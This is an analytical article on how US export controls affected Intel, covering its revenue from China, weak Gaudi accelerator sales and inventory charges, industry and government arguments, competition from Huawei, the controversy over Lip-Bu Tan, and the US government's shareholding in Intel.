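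### China's share of Intel's revenue

China accounted for 27% of Intel's revenue in 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Brings Gaudi2 Accelerator to China* (2023). In its annual report for 2025, Intel gave these figures for the next three years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billed to customers in China | $14.9 billion | $15.5 billion | $12.7 billion |
| China's share of revenue | 27% | 29% | 24% |
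| Billed to customers in the US | $14.0 billion | $13.0 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Total revenue | $54.2 billion | $53.1 billion | $52.9 billion |

The figures depend on where Intel sends the bill, so they are only a rough guide to Chinese demand. A factory in China may put an Intel processor into a laptop that someone buys in Europe.

The table doesn't separate processors from Gaudi, but Intel's company-wide results show that Gaudi could have contributed only a small part. In 2025 its PC division had revenue of $32.2 billion. Its data-centre division, which includes Gaudi, had $16.9 billion, most of it from Xeon server processors. Export Compliance Daily reported that when BIS tightened the AI chip rules in October 2023, it also exempted certain consumer chips, such as those in laptops, phones and gaming machines.

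Intel's billings to China rose in 2024, the first full year after that rule ended sales of the HL-225B, then fell by $2.8 billion, or 18%, in 2025. Export controls may explain part of the fall. Intel told investors that the new administration's tighter controls and trade measures had led to "additional sales reductions" that year, but it did not say how large they were. It also described tariffs, PC makers using up their stocks, and a shortage of capacity in its own factories. American billings rose by almost exactly as much as Chinese billings fell, so some customers may have moved their purchasing from China to the United States.

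The United States also restricts sales to certain Chinese technology companies, some of them Intel's customers, and these restrictions can cover processors far below the performance thresholds in the AI chip rules. They have probably reduced Intel's sales more than the limits on Gaudi have. Intel also warned that export restrictions could prevent it from sending security updates to some customers, which would leave their machines open to attack.

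### How Gaudi sold

Intel had forecast more than $500 million of Gaudi sales for 2024 but abandoned the forecast during the year, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. If Intel had met the forecast, and China had bought the same share of Gaudi as of Intel's other products, Gaudi sales there would have come to about $146 million, less than 1% of what Intel billed to China that year. Even if the whole $500 million had come from China, it would have been about 3% of those billings.

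Intel was left with chips it couldn't sell. Each reporting period, it compares its stock, including unfinished chips, with the number it expects to sell, and records a charge for the lost value of any excess. For Gaudi, these charges were $922 million in 2024 and $375 million in 2025, about $1.3 billion in all. The 2024 charge was nearly twice that year's Gaudi sales forecast, which suggests that Intel had prepared for far more demand than it found.

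The export rules could have caused part of this loss. Intel lists export controls among the factors in its demand forecasts, so cards that it could no longer sell in China because of a new rule could have added to the charges. But Intel reported a single Gaudi figure for each year and attributed both to its unsuccessful effort to compete with Gaudi. It could also have offered leftover HL-225B cards to customers in Europe, though they would have had little reason to choose a card with three ports missing.

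Gaudi's record outside China supports Intel's explanation. Intel told shareholders in its annual report for 2023 that Gaudi 2 was showing "robust performance compared with peers". But by April 2025 Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, was pointing to Gaudi's poor reception and to Intel's cancellation of Falcon Shores, its planned successor, according to Wccftech's *Intel Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025). After Intel published its results for 2025, the German technology site heise wrote in *Intel posts smaller loss than expected* that the company still had no AI accelerator that the largest cloud companies liked. Amazon and Microsoft don't need an export licence to buy Gaudi cards for their American data centres, so the controls can't explain why they bought so few.

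There is little evidence about Gaudi sales in China. Zuhair, in *Intel Sees No Leverage From the Trump Administration*, wrote that Intel had "tech giants like ByteDance as its sole clients" there. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a plausible customer because it needs many AI chips. But Zuhair gave no source, number of cards or date, and it is unclear whether he meant one customer or several. He also judged that the licence requirement of April 2025 would hurt Intel much less than Nvidia, which stood to lose billions of dollars. That fits Gaudi's weak sales elsewhere.

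The controls may have deprived Intel of a chance to attract Chinese developers to Gaudi, a loss that wouldn't appear in its accounts. TechPowerUp reported that when Intel launched the HL-225B, Chinese companies were so short of Nvidia's chips that some bought smuggled ones. Intel offered Gaudi 2 as an alternative to Nvidia's A100. A company that can't get its first choice has more reason to spend months adapting its software to another chip. If enough Chinese companies had done so, Gaudi might have gained the developers it lacked elsewhere.

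But Intel owed much of this opportunity to the controls themselves. Without the 2022 rule, which kept Nvidia's A100 out of China, Chinese buyers could have gone on ordering from Nvidia. The 2023 rule then took the opportunity away, but it isn't clear that Gaudi lost more sales in China than it gained from the two rules together.

### The argument that China pays for American chips

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, argued in Washington in 2023 that sales to China helped pay for research and for new factories in the United States. When BIS announced the October 2023 rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Intel and other American chipmakers, responded in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily. It said that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm the American industry without making the country safer, and could "encourage overseas customers to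 look elsewhere". It asked the government to coordinate with allies so that foreign competitors would face the same limits.

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said American firms would lose the most profitable part of their market, and with it money they would otherwise spend on research for the next generation of chips.

In 2025, Intel kept about 35 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of making its products. If Chinese sales earned that average margin, they contributed about $4.4 billion in gross profit, almost a third of the $13.8 billion that Intel spent on research and development. Intel made an operating loss of $2.2 billion that year, which would have been about three times as large without the Chinese sales and with no cuts elsewhere.

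By the same calculation, the hypothetical $146 million of Chinese Gaudi sales in 2024 would have contributed about $48 million at Intel's average margin that year, or 0.3% of its research budget.

The argument about factories has the same weakness. A modern chip factory costs so much to build and equip that its owner has to spread the expense over an enormous number of chips. Intel says its newest manufacturing processes need more volume than its own products can provide. Selling Xeon processors in China helps fill Intel's factories, but selling Gaudi cards doesn't, because TSMC makes the Gaudi chips in Taiwan. Even for processors, the argument depends on Intel having spare capacity. In late 2025 Intel couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so it could have sold at least some of the processors meant for China to other customers.

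Gelsinger's argument is therefore strongest as a warning about what the controls might lead to. If Washington extended them to ordinary processors, or if Chinese companies stopped trusting American suppliers of any kind, Intel could lose billions of dollars a year. The limits on AI accelerators put much less of its revenue at risk.

### The government's answer

BIS did not dispute that the controls would cost companies sales, but argued that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The HL-225B's specifications support that view, since the card kept all of Gaudi 2's computing power and seven-eighths of its Ethernet bandwidth.

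Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in October 2023 that the new rule was meant to control access to computing power, which would "significantly slow" China's work on the most advanced AI. She also said the administration did not want to be more restrictive than necessary. On the industry's request for joint action, an official said only that the government was talking to its allies and working towards coordination.

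In December Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to fit just under a limit, she would restrict that chip too. Intel listed its two Gaudi 3 cards for China four months later. It risked losing the product even if it followed the published rule exactly, as apparently happened in April 2025.

Elizabeth Rosenberg of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told reporters that the October 2023 rule reflected a better understanding of how companies legally get around controls. She considered the controls justified on security grounds, but acknowledged that they made it harder for American chipmakers to compete abroad. She also said the rule did not address Chinese companies renting American chips through cloud services. Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed the rule and wanted "continued vigilance"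 against workarounds.

### Would Chinese buyers turn to other chips?

If customers look elsewhere, as the trade association warned, Chinese companies are the most likely to benefit, because the American controls also apply to Nvidia and AMD. Zuhair expected the April 2025 restrictions to push buyers towards Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Intel told investors that it could face more competition from companies supported by the Chinese government, and named SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, among those investing heavily in advanced technology.

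Gelsinger's successor, Lip-Bu Tan, went further in an October 2026 interview with Nikkei Asia. Asked whether Chinese chips could catch up with American ones in five to ten years, Tan replied that he didn't think the gap was very large even now, according to 凤凰网科技's *中美芯片差距有多大* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. His answer was short, gave no figures and didn't specify which chips he meant. The gap in laptop processors may be quite different from the gap in AI accelerators, where Intel itself is well behind Nvidia.

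A narrow gap would not settle the argument either. The controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which helps Huawei improve. But the Chinese government was subsidising its chip industry long before October 2022, and Huawei would have tried to compete anyway. Measuring the harm the controls have done would require knowing how quickly Chinese chips would have improved without them.

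Software written for Nvidia's chips is hard to move to other chips, which affects both sides of the dispute. Intel acknowledged the problem when it told investors that its AI competitors had "more established offerings and ecosystems", meaning the software and developers that support a chip. The problem also makes it harder for Huawei to replace Nvidia, at least until Chinese developers have no other choice.

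Some opponents of the controls argue that selling American chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This might be true of Nvidia's chips, because so many Chinese developers already use its software. It would have been a poor reason to allow sales of Gaudi, since few developers anywhere had adopted Intel's software and China could easily have given it up.

### The dispute over Lip-Bu Tan

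Intel's relationship with the government became more complicated after the company appointed Tan in March 2025. Tan had invested in hundreds of Chinese technology companies, some with links to the military, according to a Reuters investigation described in China Money Network's *Intel’s China Ties Drew Trump’s Scrutiny as CHIPS Funds Were Held* (2026). He had also run Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip design tools, when it made illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million, but prosecutors did not charge Tan.

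President Trump called Tan "highly CONFLICTED" and demanded his resignation. On 11 August 2025 Tan had a 40-minute meeting in the Oval Office with Trump and two members of his cabinet, Howard Lutnick (commerce) and Scott Bessent (treasury). Tan presented his background in China as an advantage, and said he couldn't have known about every deal made by the companies he had invested in. In a letter he shared with Intel's board, he promised to give up his Chinese holdings and put the proceeds in a blind trust.

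None of these accusations concerned Gaudi or Intel's own compliance with the AI chip rules, but they would have made it awkward for Tan to ask the same officials for easier sales to China. Intel also needed the administration to release most of its subsidy under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. The administration had put that money on hold.

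### The government as shareholder

Eleven days after the meeting, Intel agreed to give the government shares in return for the money. The Commerce Department paid the remaining $5.7 billion of the subsidy and received 275 million shares. Intel set aside another 159 million shares to hand over as it earned $3.2 billion from a separate programme to make chips for national security. In total, the government would hold 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The government's stake fell to about 8.2% in August 2026, when Intel sold new shares to other investors, according to 凤凰网科技.

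The Commerce Department, through BIS, helps decide on export licences for a company in which it owns shares. The government would benefit from a higher share price, which gives officials a possible motive to approve Intel's sales. Three other departments also review applications, which limits how far Commerce could favour Intel on its own.

The published rules show no sign of such favour so far. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026, but Gaudi 3, Intel's newest accelerator on sale, does not. But BIS decides on individual licences in private, so favourable treatment there would be harder to detect.

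The government could also use its shares to influence Intel. Tan told Nikkei Asia that the administration had no policy of doing so and that Intel remained independent. The agreement partly supports him, because the government promised to vote as Intel's board recommends, with some exceptions. But officials could influence Intel without using those votes, because they also regulate it. Intel warned investors about the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws that affect the company. It also said that having the government as a shareholder could bring new restrictions in other countries, where Intel makes 70% of its sales.

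Administration officials disagree about chip exports. Bessent challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room in November 2026, shortly before BIS announced its rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). They disagree mainly about Nvidia, whose chips Chinese companies want far more than they want Gaudi.
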